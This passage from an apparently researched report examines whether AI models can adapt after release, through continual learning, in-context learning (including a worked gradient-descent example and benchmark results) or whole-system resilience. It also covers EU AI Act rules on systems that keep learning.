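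Patel's own experience also counts against this view. When he writes an essay with an LLM, its first suggestions are bad, so he rewrites the paragraphs and shows the model his versions. After about four paragraphs, its suggestions for the next one become good. The model has picked up something about his taste with its weights unchanged, but it bothers him that this understanding disappears when the session ends. He makes the same complaint in his saxophone story, where each new student starts again with only the notes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the loss to amnesia in which a person can't form new memories.

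Patel's arguments support the claim that little of what a model learns in use will last, but not that it learns nothing. Even the weaker claim needs some care, because a harness can save notes between sessions. Patel knows this, but objects that notes leave out too much of what a person would have absorbed.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik also soften their position towards the end of their paper. They describe recent work on LLMs, speech recognition and robots that adapt at run time as exciting, but consider these adaptations "minor variations over an overall rigid system" compared with children, who learn a whole language after "deployment". This weakens their claim from "essentially nothing" to far less than a child, which is easier to defend but needs measurement. They suggest comparing how many attempts people and AI agents need to learn a new video game, or how many hours of exposure they need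 to learn a language.

How much the loss matters depends on the job. An agent that forgets everything overnight can still work around a read-only folder each morning after one failed save. A video editor who forgot the client's taste every night would be much less useful, because most of the skill Patel pays for builds up over months.

### Anthropic's reply and the forecasts

The best-known optimists about continual learning work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the summer of 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer reports that some people wondered whether Anthropic's researchers knew something that others in the field didn't.

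Amodei explained his reasoning in a February 2026 interview with Patel. One of his two replies involves solving the problem, and the other is that models may not need to learn on the job the way people do. Training gives them far broader knowledge than any employee has, and they can learn more from their context. He compared this in-context learning to human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". A model can read a million tokens (pieces of text, roughly a word each) at once, while a person would need days or weeks to read that much.

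Amodei's main example was programming. A new engineer might need six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read the code into its context and start work. He said that customers seldom complain about Claude Code's lack of experience at their company. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of the work, and he didn't know how many other jobs have anything like it. This objection seems fair. A video editor can look up old edits, but the reasons for them may never have been written down. Amodei replied that an AI editor could study the earlier interviews, read the audience's comments and ask the staff questions.

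The two also disagreed about whether longer contexts could hold six months of experience. Patel said that context lengths had grown quickly until 2023 but then stayed roughly level, and that models reportedly perform worse with very long ones. Amodei regards this as an engineering problem. For instance, a model may do badly if its developers trained it on shorter contexts than it has to handle in use.

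Amodei still saw a good chance that someone would solve continual learning itself "within the next year or two", that is, by early 2028. He guessed, at about even odds, that an AI with six months' experience would be as good as Patel's human editor in one to three years. In June 2025, Patel had given even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that he gave the same odds for the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up AI research before then.

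These forecasts are hard to compare because "solved" can mean different things. In December 2025, Patel predicted that AI companies would probably release something called continual learning in 2026. He expected it to be real progress, but thought that reaching the human level could take another five to ten years. If "solved" is defined loosely enough, he and Douglas could both be right.

By the end of November 2026, with a month of Douglas's year left, no leading developer appears to have announced a solution. Anthropic was still preparing its next model in the usual way. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company had postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to work on security. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, since a company could pre-train a new model and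 also let it learn after release. But it does mean that developers have not yet stopped making new models in favor of one that keeps learning.

The people who think current models lack something basic haven't changed their minds, though they disagree about how hard it will be to fix. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", and he and Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. LeCun has left Meta for his own startup, AMI. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers LLMs a dead end and wants to build "world models" instead. Like Sutskever and Amodei, Sutton and LeCun now have businesses that depend partly on their being right about this.

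LeCun's latest argument is about training data. In remarks reported in late November by the Chinese news article *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (IT之家), he estimates that a large LLM is trained on about 100 terabytes of text, and that a child takes in about as much through the eyes by the age of four, from 16,000 waking hours at two megabytes per second. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. Even if he is right, video would not by itself solve the problem he raised with Dupoux and Malik, because a model trained on video and then frozen would still depend on engineers to update its weights.

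## The view that models adapt within their context

The opposing view is that a model can learn from what it reads even though its weights stay the same. As a language model processes its context, it computes temporary numbers called activations, and new text can change what the model does by changing them. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes in-context learning this way.

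Interest in this ability grew in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 proved able to pick up many tasks from a few examples in the prompt. *When Context Sticks* (2026) credits the GPT-3 work with the idea that such models learn in two loops. In the outer loop, training adjusts the weights over a wide range of tasks. In the inner loop, during use, the model adjusts its internal representations to fit the examples in the prompt. If this is right, training gives a model a way to learn as well as knowledge, and run-time learning happens in the internal representations rather than where Dupoux, LeCun and Malik look for it.

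Most research on in-context learning uses examples with answers, because these are easy to vary and score. *Nested Learning* (2025) defines in-context learning more broadly, as a model's ability to adapt to and learn from any given context. An agent that reads "permission denied" needs this broader ability, since nobody has shown it a worked example of what to do next.

### A learning step inside one layer

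The clearest evidence that a network with fixed weights can run a learning procedure comes from very small networks. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single layer can reproduce one step of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Gradient descent measures the error on some examples, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect that error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

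Suppose the task is to predict a number *y* from a number *x* with a line through the origin, *y* = *wx*. There are two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the slope *w* starts at 0. The error is the squared difference between prediction and answer, averaged over the *N* examples and halved:

*L*(*w*) = (1/2*N*) Σ (*wxᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

The gradient, which is the rate at which *L* changes with *w*, is (1/*N*) Σ (*wxᵢ* − *yᵢ*)*xᵢ*. At *w* = 0 this gives ½ × [(0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2] = −5. With a step size of 0.4, the new slope is 0 − 0.4 × (−5) = 2. The line now fits both examples and predicts 6 for the input 3.

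A layer can get the same answer without changing any weights. Most LLMs are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. An attention layer computes a key, a value and a query from each token. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query by every key, uses the products to weight the values, and adds the weighted sum to the token. A standard transformer first uses a function called softmax to turn the products into positive shares that add up to 1. Von Oswald and colleagues left softmax out, which makes the attention linear.

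In this construction, each example is a token (*x*, *y*), and the new input is the token (3, 0). The weights make the key and the query both equal to *x*, and the value equal to the starting line's error on that example, which is −*y* when the starting slope is 0. They then multiply the sum by the step size divided by the number of examples, here 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2.

| Token | Key | Value | Query (3) × key | Result × value |
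|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | −2 | 3 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | −4 | 6 | −24 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The last column adds up to −30, and 0.2 × (−30) = −6. The layer adds −6 to the second entry of the new token, making the token (3, −6). Reversing the sign of that entry gives the prediction 6. The two calculations always agree because both multiply each example's error by its input and by the new input, then add up the results.

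The layer behaves as though it had learned the slope 2, but it never stores that value. If the context contains (1, 3) and (2, 6) instead, the same weights predict 9 for the input 3. Someone who saw only the inputs and outputs would say that the layer had learned a different rule, and in this sense a frozen model can change its behaviour.

The layer can't adapt to every set of examples. Given (1, 1) and (2, 4), which come from the rule *y* = *x*², it predicts 5.4 for the input 3 instead of 9, because it can only fit straight lines. Given (2, 4) and (4, 8), which fit the original rule, it predicts 24 instead of 6, because the step size of 0.4 suited small inputs and is far too big for these. The learning procedure is part of the weights, so the layer can't correct it during use.

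### Does training find such weights?

Constructing weights by hand proves only that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on regression tasks, never repeating a task. Each task had ten examples, with ten numbers per input. On 10,000 new tasks, the layer's predictions very closely matched those of one step of gradient descent. After a correction for scale, the trained weights also matched the hand-constructed ones, and a layer using the average of the two sets of weights did equally well.

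When the inputs were larger than those in training, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse together, for the same reason that the example above gave 24. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) supports this finding by proving that a single layer of this kind can't do better than one step of gradient descent.

Networks with several layers take several steps of gradient descent. After training, they beat plain gradient descent and behaved much like a variant that also transforms the input data at each step. When von Oswald and colleagues added the nonlinear layers that ordinary transformers have, the networks could fit both lines and sine waves. They also tried giving *x* and *y* as separate tokens, which is closer to how text arrives. A two-layer network then seemed to use its first layer to copy each pair into one token and its second to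 take one step of gradient descent.

These networks differ greatly from large language models. A single attention layer with softmax did not match gradient descent. Adding a second set of attention weights helped a lot, but the layer still had trouble reaching the same accuracy. Von Oswald and colleagues say their findings cover small transformers and simple regression problems, and they expect the findings to explain only part of how in-context learning works.

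Tests on an actual language model gave less support to the idea that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) compared in-context learning in LLaMA-7B, a model trained on ordinary text, with real gradient descent on the same examples. The order of the examples affected the two differently, and they changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. Shen and colleagues consider the equivalence an open hypothesis.

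Other researchers had reported that in-context learning and gradient descent look alike inside language models, but *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) found that untrained transformers score as well as trained ones on the similarity measures. A network with random weights has not been trained to learn from its context, so a high score on those measures is weak evidence that the two processes are alike.

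So a fixed network can run a learning procedure, and training can produce that procedure without anyone designing it. It is still unclear which procedures large models run. I think this question matters less for adaptation than the attention it has received would suggest, since a model could adapt well by a method other than gradient descent.

### Agents that collect their own evidence

An agent can gather its own evidence, whereas in the regression example somebody else supplied the examples. After the failed save to /workspace, for instance, the model may reason that either the folder is read-only or the disk is full. This reasoning is added to the context after the error message, and the agent can then list the folder's permissions to help tell which explanation is right. Once it has saved the file elsewhere, it can open the file to check that the counts are there.

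Like a learning algorithm, this process involves an attempt, an error and a correction. But the agent corrects itself by writing a sentence or a new command, whereas gradient descent makes small changes to the model's weights. A single observation can be enough to change the agent's whole plan. The agent can also choose an action because its result will be informative. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik wanted System B to do this, but they also wanted what it learned to be stored in the weights.

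In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort the ways a system can improve during use into two groups. Test-time learning changes some state of the system, which can be its prompt, hidden states or memory as well as its weights. Test-time scaling uses more computation on a problem, for example through longer reasoning, repeated attempts or tools, usually without lasting changes to the system. They exclude improvements that reach users only through a separate round of training.

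The agent in the folder example could belong to either group, because the survey lists feedback from tools and environments as a signal for learning and tool use as a form of scaling. Niu and colleagues accept that the boundary isn't strict, but getting new evidence differs in practice from thinking more. An agent that reasons for an hour before its first save may come up with a backup plan, but it can't find out that this particular folder is read-only until it checks the folder or tries to save. Experiments on changed tasks can test whether more reasoning helps once the evidence is in the context.

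### Does the context only select an old skill?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that large models don't learn from their context. The model may already have the skills it needs, and the context may only determine which one it uses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar description of in-context learning, in which the examples lead the model to activate the right part of the knowledge stored in its parameters.

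Translation is a good example for the sceptic. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) points out that a few pairs of English and Spanish sentences will get a model to translate, although the pairs don't come close to specifying how translation works. The model must have learned Spanish in training. It could also have learned in training how to deal with a read-only folder, since that problem is common in any large model's training text.

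Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) add a theoretical argument in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. They assume that a model's training text is a mixture of many hidden tasks and prove, under some further mild assumptions, that the model can then handle one of these tasks efficiently from examples in its context. In their analysis, the model is identifying the task more than learning it. However, the proof assumes that the mixture already contains the task, so it doesn't show what happens when the task is missing.

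To find out, researchers have tried to build tasks that a model can't simply recognise. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish task recognition, in which the model spots a familiar task and applies what it knows, from task learning, in which it picks up a new link between inputs and labels. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models of various sizes on 16 classification datasets, such as film reviews that the model has to sort into positive and negative. They gave each model up to 32 examples and changed the labels in three ways:

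- With correct labels, recognition and learning can both help.
- With random labels, a glowing review may carry the label "negative". The model can still recognise that the task is about sentiment, but the pairs teach it nothing useful.
- With abstract labels, a number stands for each class and there are no instructions. The model has to use the pairs to work out what each number means. The researchers reassigned the numbers for every test item, because models tend to associate 0 with "negative".

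The smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about ten percentage points through recognition alone, when given just eight examples with random labels. Bigger models did hardly any better, and more examples didn't help much either. With abstract labels, small models did poorly, but accuracy rose steeply with model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary numbers for labels as with the correct labels. They probably couldn't have done this without using the pairs of inputs and labels.

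It may not take much learning, though. A model that already understands sentiment only needs to find out whether 1 means good or bad. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be mapping the patterns back to concepts from its training, which could be called an advanced form of task recognition. Accuracy with abstract labels also rose more slowly on the harder task of judging how the meanings of two sentences are related.

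### Ciphers

In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) made recognition harder by disguising the inputs as well. They replaced part of the vocabulary with unrelated words of similar frequency. In one version the replacement was consistent, so every "school" became "apple". In the other, each occurrence of "school" became a different word picked at random. Both versions garble the same words, but only the first has a code that a model could work out, so any advantage on the consistent version measures learning.

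With 20 examples, the models were more accurate with the consistent cipher than with the random one in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The differences ranged from a loss of 0.5 percentage points to a gain of 9.5. On Amazon reviews, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 72.3% with the consistent cipher and 64.7% with the random one. With 50 examples, that gap grew to about ten points.

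These gaps are small, but the test is demanding. Fang and colleagues chose examples that contained words from the test item when possible, but 20 short texts still give a model few chances to work out what each replacement means. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did better overall without showing a larger gap, which is harder to explain because Pan and colleagues had found that learning increases with size. The two studies may measure different things, as new meanings for two labels are much easier to learn than new meanings for hundreds of words.

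Evidence from inside the models also suggests that recognition and learning happen together. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identified separate groups of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, for recognising a task and for learning it. Disabling the recognition heads left the model unable to recognise the task, while disabling the learning heads mainly made its answers less accurate.

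Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) also found mixed results in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. In their experiments, predictions almost always depended on the labels in the context, and models could learn truly novel tasks. But the models struggled to fully overcome preferences from their training. This could be a problem for an agent in a changed environment, because it would need to stop doing what usually works.

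### Parity, mazes and vending machines

The largest recent test of the sceptical view is *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), by Adrian de Wynter of Microsoft and the University of York. De Wynter gave four LLMs up to 100 examples of nine artificial tasks and collected 1.89 million predictions from each model. The tasks included deciding whether a string has an even number of zeros, whether one string is the reverse of another, and whether a list of moves leads out of a maze. Most of the data consisted of symbols instead of ordinary language, so that the models had to rely on the examples. Because 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, a model that had learned a task could score at most about 95%.

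For five of the tasks, de Wynter also trained simple conventional methods, such as decision trees, and reported results for the best one. The LLM figures below are averages over the four models, using whichever prompt worked best.

| Task | LLM average | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 87% |
| Check a vending machine's final balance | 81% | 84% |
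| Even number of zeros | 80% | 95% |
| Follow operations on a stack of symbols | 73% | 72% |
| Reversed string | 61% | 72% |

All of these are yes-or-no questions with balanced answers, so guessing would score 50%. On the maze task the models averaged 63%, 31 points below the pattern task, although in theory the same simple type of machine can solve both. They scored only 16% when they had to calculate the vending machine's balance themselves. The best results mostly required 50 or 100 examples, far more than the handful people usually associate with in-context learning.

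Some findings support the view that models learn within their context. De Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, and given enough examples the models did about as well as with sensible instructions. So the models can't have used the instructions to select a skill, although they might have used the examples.

However, accuracy tended to fall when the test items came from a different distribution than the examples, and it fell fastest for prompts that asked the model to reason in steps. De Wynter's definition of learning, taken from a standard theory, requires a learner to keep its error low on *any* distribution of inputs. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, but not a robust one.

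Defenders have a good answer to part of this, which is that brittleness isn't a sign that no learning took place. De Wynter's conventional methods also got worse on unfamiliar distributions in every task except the one about zeros, and nobody doubts that a decision tree learns from its training data. Gradient descent got worse as well in von Oswald's experiments. Brittleness is still a serious weakness in a system that has to adapt.

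The models are also old (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5 date from 2023 and 2024), and each had to answer in a single call, with no chance to test an idea and revise it. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which produce long chains of reasoning by default, and expects they would do better but remain brittle and inconsistent between tasks.

### Invented laws and languages

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark that uses more realistic material. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing knowledge unlikely to be in models' training data, with 1,899 tasks based on them. One context might set out the legal system of a fictional country, and the model would have to decide cases under it. Others present made-up programming languages, altered scientific definitions or niche product manuals.

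A model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks without the context, while ten leading models given the context solved 17.2% on average, and the best of them, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The models must have got something new from the context, because they could solve almost none of the tasks without it, and this supports the view that they adapt. But they still failed more than three quarters of the time when the context contained all the necessary information, which counts against it. They did worst, at 11.8%, on tasks where they had to discover a law from experimental data or work within a simulated environment, and these are probably the tasks most like adapting to an unfamiliar world.

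OpenAI and other developers have released stronger models since then, so the scores are probably out of date, but the explanation for the failures may hold for longer. Dou and colleagues found that many errors came from models ignoring what the context contained. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements in CL-bench tasks to the task or its context, mostly to explicit statements. Only 0.4% had no basis there, and the rest were text snippets too short to judge. Yet twelve existing methods for helping models use their context brought limited gains over giving them the full text.

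A model may take in new information and then fail to act on it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) gave models new meanings defined only in the context. Models whose internals the researchers could inspect encoded these meanings in their activations but had trouble using them in simple tasks. The best commercial reasoning models also failed to use new patterns reliably. For an agent, this would be like writing "the folder is read-only" in its reasoning and then trying to save there again.

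### How much there is to select from

The defenders' best reply to the selection objection is that selecting and learning aren't really opposites. The linear layer in the worked example can only produce lines through the origin, so one could say that it selects a line it already had. But it selects from infinitely many lines and uses the errors on its examples to find the right one, which is what people normally mean by fitting a model to data. *In-Context Language Learning* similarly says that models seem capable of some "real learning", because they can infer a function from a continuous or combinatorial range of possibilities, not only from a fixed list of skills.

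The objection is strongest when the model has only a few options to choose from. Choosing between "translate into Spanish" and "translate into French" involves little learning, as does working out which of two numbers means "positive". Decoding a cipher or applying an invented legal code involves more. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) suggests testing how a model's ability to learn a new task depends on how that task relates to those in its training. That seems better than asking whether in-context learning is learning at all.

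Adapting can also require only choosing among familiar responses. The agent that finds the folder is read-only has to notice that its plan has failed, find out why, and pick a response that works, but it doesn't have to invent the idea of saving a file elsewhere. The sceptic's point matters much more when no familiar response fits, as in ARC-AGI-3's games, which have unstated rules. There the model has to put together something new from what it has just seen, and the evidence from CL-bench supports the defenders least in such cases.

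## The view that the model itself need not adapt

The argument over weights and contexts matters less if a model seldom has to learn anything during use. Some engineers want to train models so broadly that few changes impair their performance. Others expect a model to fail sometimes, and rely on the software and people around it to detect the failure, limit the damage and repair the model. With either approach, the system may keep working when the world changes, even if the model never identifies what changed.

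### Training for many worlds

An agent that learns by trial and error often practises in a single environment. Training looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high reward there. To make the policy more robust, developers can use a different environment *e* for each practice run and look for the π that maximises

E*ₑ*[*R*(π, *e*)]

Here *R* is the total reward the policy earns in one environment, and E*ₑ* is the average over all environments. A strategy that depends on a quirk of one environment now does badly in many others. For the terminal agent, a developer could make /workspace read-only in some runs, fill the disk in others and leave the computer unchanged in the rest. Always saving to /workspace would then fail so often that training would favour an agent that checks before saving.

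Balloch expects an agent prepared in this way to be less sensitive even to changes that it never met in training. He still warns about how much training it takes to cover enough variations, and simple arithmetic shows why. If an agent's plans depend on twenty yes-or-no facts about the computer, those facts can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or just over a million, and every further fact doubles the number. A model that generalises well doesn't have to practise every combination, so it needs less training than this count suggests. But if nobody thought to vary a particular fact, more computing power won't add it to the training.

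Balloch also points out that adapting lets an agent change its behaviour permanently to match the new environment. In one of his test environments, only a yellow key opens a locked door at first, but after a change only a blue key does. Varied training might produce an agent that tries the yellow key and then the blue one. It would always get through the door, but after the change it would waste time on the yellow key in every run.

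If the detour adds 20 steps to each run, and learning to go straight to the blue key takes 2,000 steps of practice, the agent needs 100 runs to make up for the practice. If the old lock returns after ten runs, the agent would have done better to keep taking the detour. These numbers are invented, but in general, the longer a change lasts, the stronger the case for adapting to it.

A robust agent can also miss an improvement. In another of Balloch's environments, touching lava ends the run, so the agent walks around it. Then the lava becomes harmless, which opens up a shorter route. An agent that keeps walking around it scores as well as before, so a test that measures only drops in performance won't detect the missed shortcut. Being able to learn doesn't guarantee that an agent will find the shortcut either. Some of the learning algorithms Balloch tested never did, because an agent has to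 touch the lava to discover that it is safe.

*Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) uses "robustness" more broadly than this report does, and describes three ways for a self-driving car to achieve it. An invariant car drives the same way in all conditions. A responsive car slows down when snow covers the road, but carries nothing over to the next trip. An adaptive car learns from experience how wind-blown dust affects its braking. Other things being equal, Jensen and colleagues would choose the invariant car because it needs no time to adjust, but they expect responsive and adaptive systems to cope with a wider range of changes.

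Under this scheme, the agent that reads "permission denied" and picks another folder is responsive, and it becomes adaptive if it also writes itself a note. It may have learned to respond to errors through broad training. So when a language model copes with many situations, this may be partly because training taught it to adapt within its context. That makes it hard to use such a model as evidence that adapting is unnecessary.

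### When the rest of the system adapts

Training can't prevent every failure, so engineers also plan for what happens afterwards. Burton, Calinescu and Mirandola's *Resilience and Antifragility of Autonomous Systems* reports on a 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, where specialists in safety, ethics and self-adaptive software discussed machines that must work in places their designers can't fully describe. The participants assumed that such machines will have flaws and that engineers must make them trustworthy anyway.

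The standard design they discuss has two parts. The managed system does the work, and the managing system oversees it in a loop of four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. All four use a shared store of knowledge. The managing system can use different methods for different steps, such as machine learning to spot unusual behaviour and explicit rules to plan the response. The participants also expect some managing systems to combine AI with people.

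One of their examples is a group of robots that deliver documents and meals in a hospital. Suppose the hospital installs glass doors, and the model that processes a robot's camera images was never trained on images of them. One cycle of failure and repair might go as follows.

| Step | What happens | Who or what adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A distance sensor detects an obstacle where the camera model reports a clear path | Nobody; the alarm works as engineers designed it |
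| Fallback | A simple controller stops the robot and calls for help | The robot as a whole, by a rule that engineers wrote in advance |
| Cover | Porters carry the meals | The hospital's staff |
| Diagnosis | Engineers study the logs and trace the errors to the glass doors | The engineers, who correct their picture of the building |
| Retraining | The developer adds images of glass doors to the training data, then trains and tests a new version | The developer, who changes the weights |
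| Return | The new version takes over deliveries | Nobody; the model now recognises the doors from the start |

The meal service is resilient because deliveries recovered. The camera model that failed never adapted, and its replacement didn't need to adapt. The porters adapted fastest, but a chart of meals delivered per hour would not show this.

The strongest argument for this arrangement is that no single part has to handle novelty very well. The distance sensor doesn't need to recognise glass, and the controller only needs to stop the robot. People do the difficult work of diagnosing what went wrong, and one diagnosis can improve every robot that uses the same model. Burton and colleagues similarly suggest that AI could analyse performance data from a fleet of self-driving cars to make both the fleet and each car resilient.

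However, the cycle can't start until something detects the problem. Jensen and colleagues warn that the performance of deep learning systems can fall off a "cliff" after a seemingly incidental change, and that such systems may be confidently wrong. A monitor that relies on the model's confidence could miss the failure, so the hospital robot needs the distance sensor as independent evidence. Jensen and colleagues say that human supervision has often been an effective backstop, but that people tend to trust automated systems too much and find it increasingly hard to predict when the systems will fail.

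The fallback also has to be safe. A working group at the Dagstuhl seminar described a basic form of resilience in which a disrupted system stays within its safety limits but may stop being useful. If doing nothing is safe, as it usually is for a robot in a corridor, the system can wait for repairs. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its fallback has to do much of the original job.

Repairing one system can also cause problems in another. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a hospital with several AI systems from different suppliers. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients afterwards for signs of deterioration, and raises the alarm sooner for those the first system rated high-risk. The first supplier then retrains its model on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system was tuned to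 the old ratings, so this change in its environment may make it perform worse, even though the alarm system itself is unchanged.

### Why testers want a model to stay the same

If a model changes after testing, the test results no longer describe the model in use. Suppose testers put a robot through 3,000 independent trials under realistic conditions, and it never fails. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the testers can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the robot updates its weights overnight, that result still holds only for the old model. The new one may be better or worse, and the testers would need another 3,000 trials to make the same claim about it from tests alone.

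This is a large part of the appeal of finishing the learning before release. Delseny and colleagues, who come from industries where lives can depend on a system, call this restriction "reasonable and pragmatic" for certification. They point out that data largely determine how a machine learning component behaves, whereas conventional software follows instructions. A component that learns during use therefore takes part of its behaviour from data that nobody has reviewed. They describe the restriction as a first step, so they don't rule out certifying such components one day.

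The Dagstuhl participants, who want machines to adapt, faced the same difficulty. One group observed that adaptation increases the number of possible behaviours, which makes verification harder. Another group asked how testers could show that a system had improved in situations that nobody had specified. The participants did not resolve how to keep a system safe after it has changed itself.

One reply to the argument from testing is that fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour. An agent that has collected three months of notes may act quite differently from the agent that passed the tests, even though its model is the same. Anyone convinced by the argument should therefore also want to control, or at least test, changes to the agent's notes, tools and instructions.

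Another reply is that the 3,000 trials were evidence about a particular model in particular conditions, and freezing the model keeps only the model fixed. Once the hospital has its glass doors, the trials in the old corridors provide little evidence about the failure rate, even if the weights have not changed since the test.

### The law on systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements for permitted systems on those it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU has postponed these requirements to late 2027 or 2028, according to Schnurr, who wrote for the think tank CERRE with support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft.

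Article 15(4) is the main provision on robustness. The European Commission's *Article 15*, from its online edition of the Act, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Providers must take both technical and organisational measures, and can achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. This fits the whole-system approach well, because a provider can rely partly on a fallback controller and trained staff, and Article 15(4) does not require the model itself to adapt.

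The wording of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act does little to separate resilience from robustness. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read the Act's rules on robustness and cybersecurity as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, and identify several legal shortcomings in those rules.

Article 15(4) also requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a hiring system might rank one group of applicants too low. The employer then hires few of them, and the system learns from the records of the people hired. It gets hardly any evidence that could correct its mistake, and may become more biased.

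Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Providers can carry out this assessment themselves for many kinds of system, including those used in hiring. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Schnurr explains that this is a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan for, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

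The European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system or its performance isn't a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This wording predates a 2026 law that amended Article 43, according to the Commission's page.

The exception is a sensible answer to the argument from testing, because the provider assesses a range of possible systems instead of one. But it seems to help least with truly novel situations, since a provider can't describe a response it hasn't thought of, though it may be able to describe the limits of one. For example, the supplier of the hospital alarm might declare that the system can move its alarm threshold between two values. The system could then respond to an unforeseen change in its patients, as long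 as moving the threshold within those limits was enough. If the system needed to use a different vital sign, the supplier would probably have to assess it again.

Schnurr's hiring examples show how hard it can be to tell whether a change is a substantial modification. An employer might periodically retrain its system on the last twelve months of applications, which is routine but could shift its accuracy for different groups. It might lower the score needed to be shortlisted, which changes the risks without changing the model or its training data. Or the supplier might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. Whether these changes are substantial modifications depends heavily on what the first assessment covered, so providers have to choose how broad to make it, which Schnurr calls a strategic choice.

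He also suggests that regulators look beyond the model when they judge whether a change is substantial. Relevant changes include new tools, new data sources, changes to the software around an agent, and revised instructions that unlock new abilities. By the same reasoning, the notes an agent writes for itself could also matter.

The Act also holds whoever makes the change responsible. If an employer substantially modifies a supplier's high-risk system, the employer becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. This works less well when nobody decided on the change. Schnurr gives the example of a general-purpose agent that starts doing high-risk work on its own, and he thinks the current rule on changed purposes doesn't suit such cases.

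Providers must also have a plan for monitoring their systems after release. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended Article 43, requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027. Monitoring and repairing a high-risk system will therefore be partly a legal matter, even if its weights never change during use.

### The antifragile objection

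Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers rely too much on tests that a system passes once, before release. They give three reasons. The world keeps changing, so tests become outdated. Even in a stable world, developers overlook rare events. And a system that never faces new challenges can lose its ability to deal with them, for instance because its developers have optimised it too narrowly. One of their examples is that people often find new ways around a language model's safeguards within days of an update.

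They want AI safety to become antifragile, or stronger through shocks. To make this precise, they compare the real world *M* with the developers' picture of it, *M*†. Let *V* be the value that a policy achieves in the real world, π* the best possible policy, and π† the policy that looks best in the developers' picture at time *t*. The "robustness gap" is

Δ(*t*) = *V*(π*) − *V*(π†)

Developers improve the policy within their current picture of the world in a fast loop, and correct that picture in a slow loop when new evidence contradicts it. Jin and Lee average the gap over the rounds of the slow loop so far. If this average tends to fall over time, the system is antifragile, and if it rises, the system is fragile. For example, gaps of 30, 20 and 10 points give running averages of 30, 25 and 20. The same gaps in reverse order give 10, 15 and 20.

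In the hospital example, *M*† is a building without glass doors. More practice in that imaginary building is fast-loop work, and it won't help the robot handle glass doors. Jin and Lee likewise argue that retraining on familiar data won't close the gap as long as developers treat the dangerous event as practically impossible.

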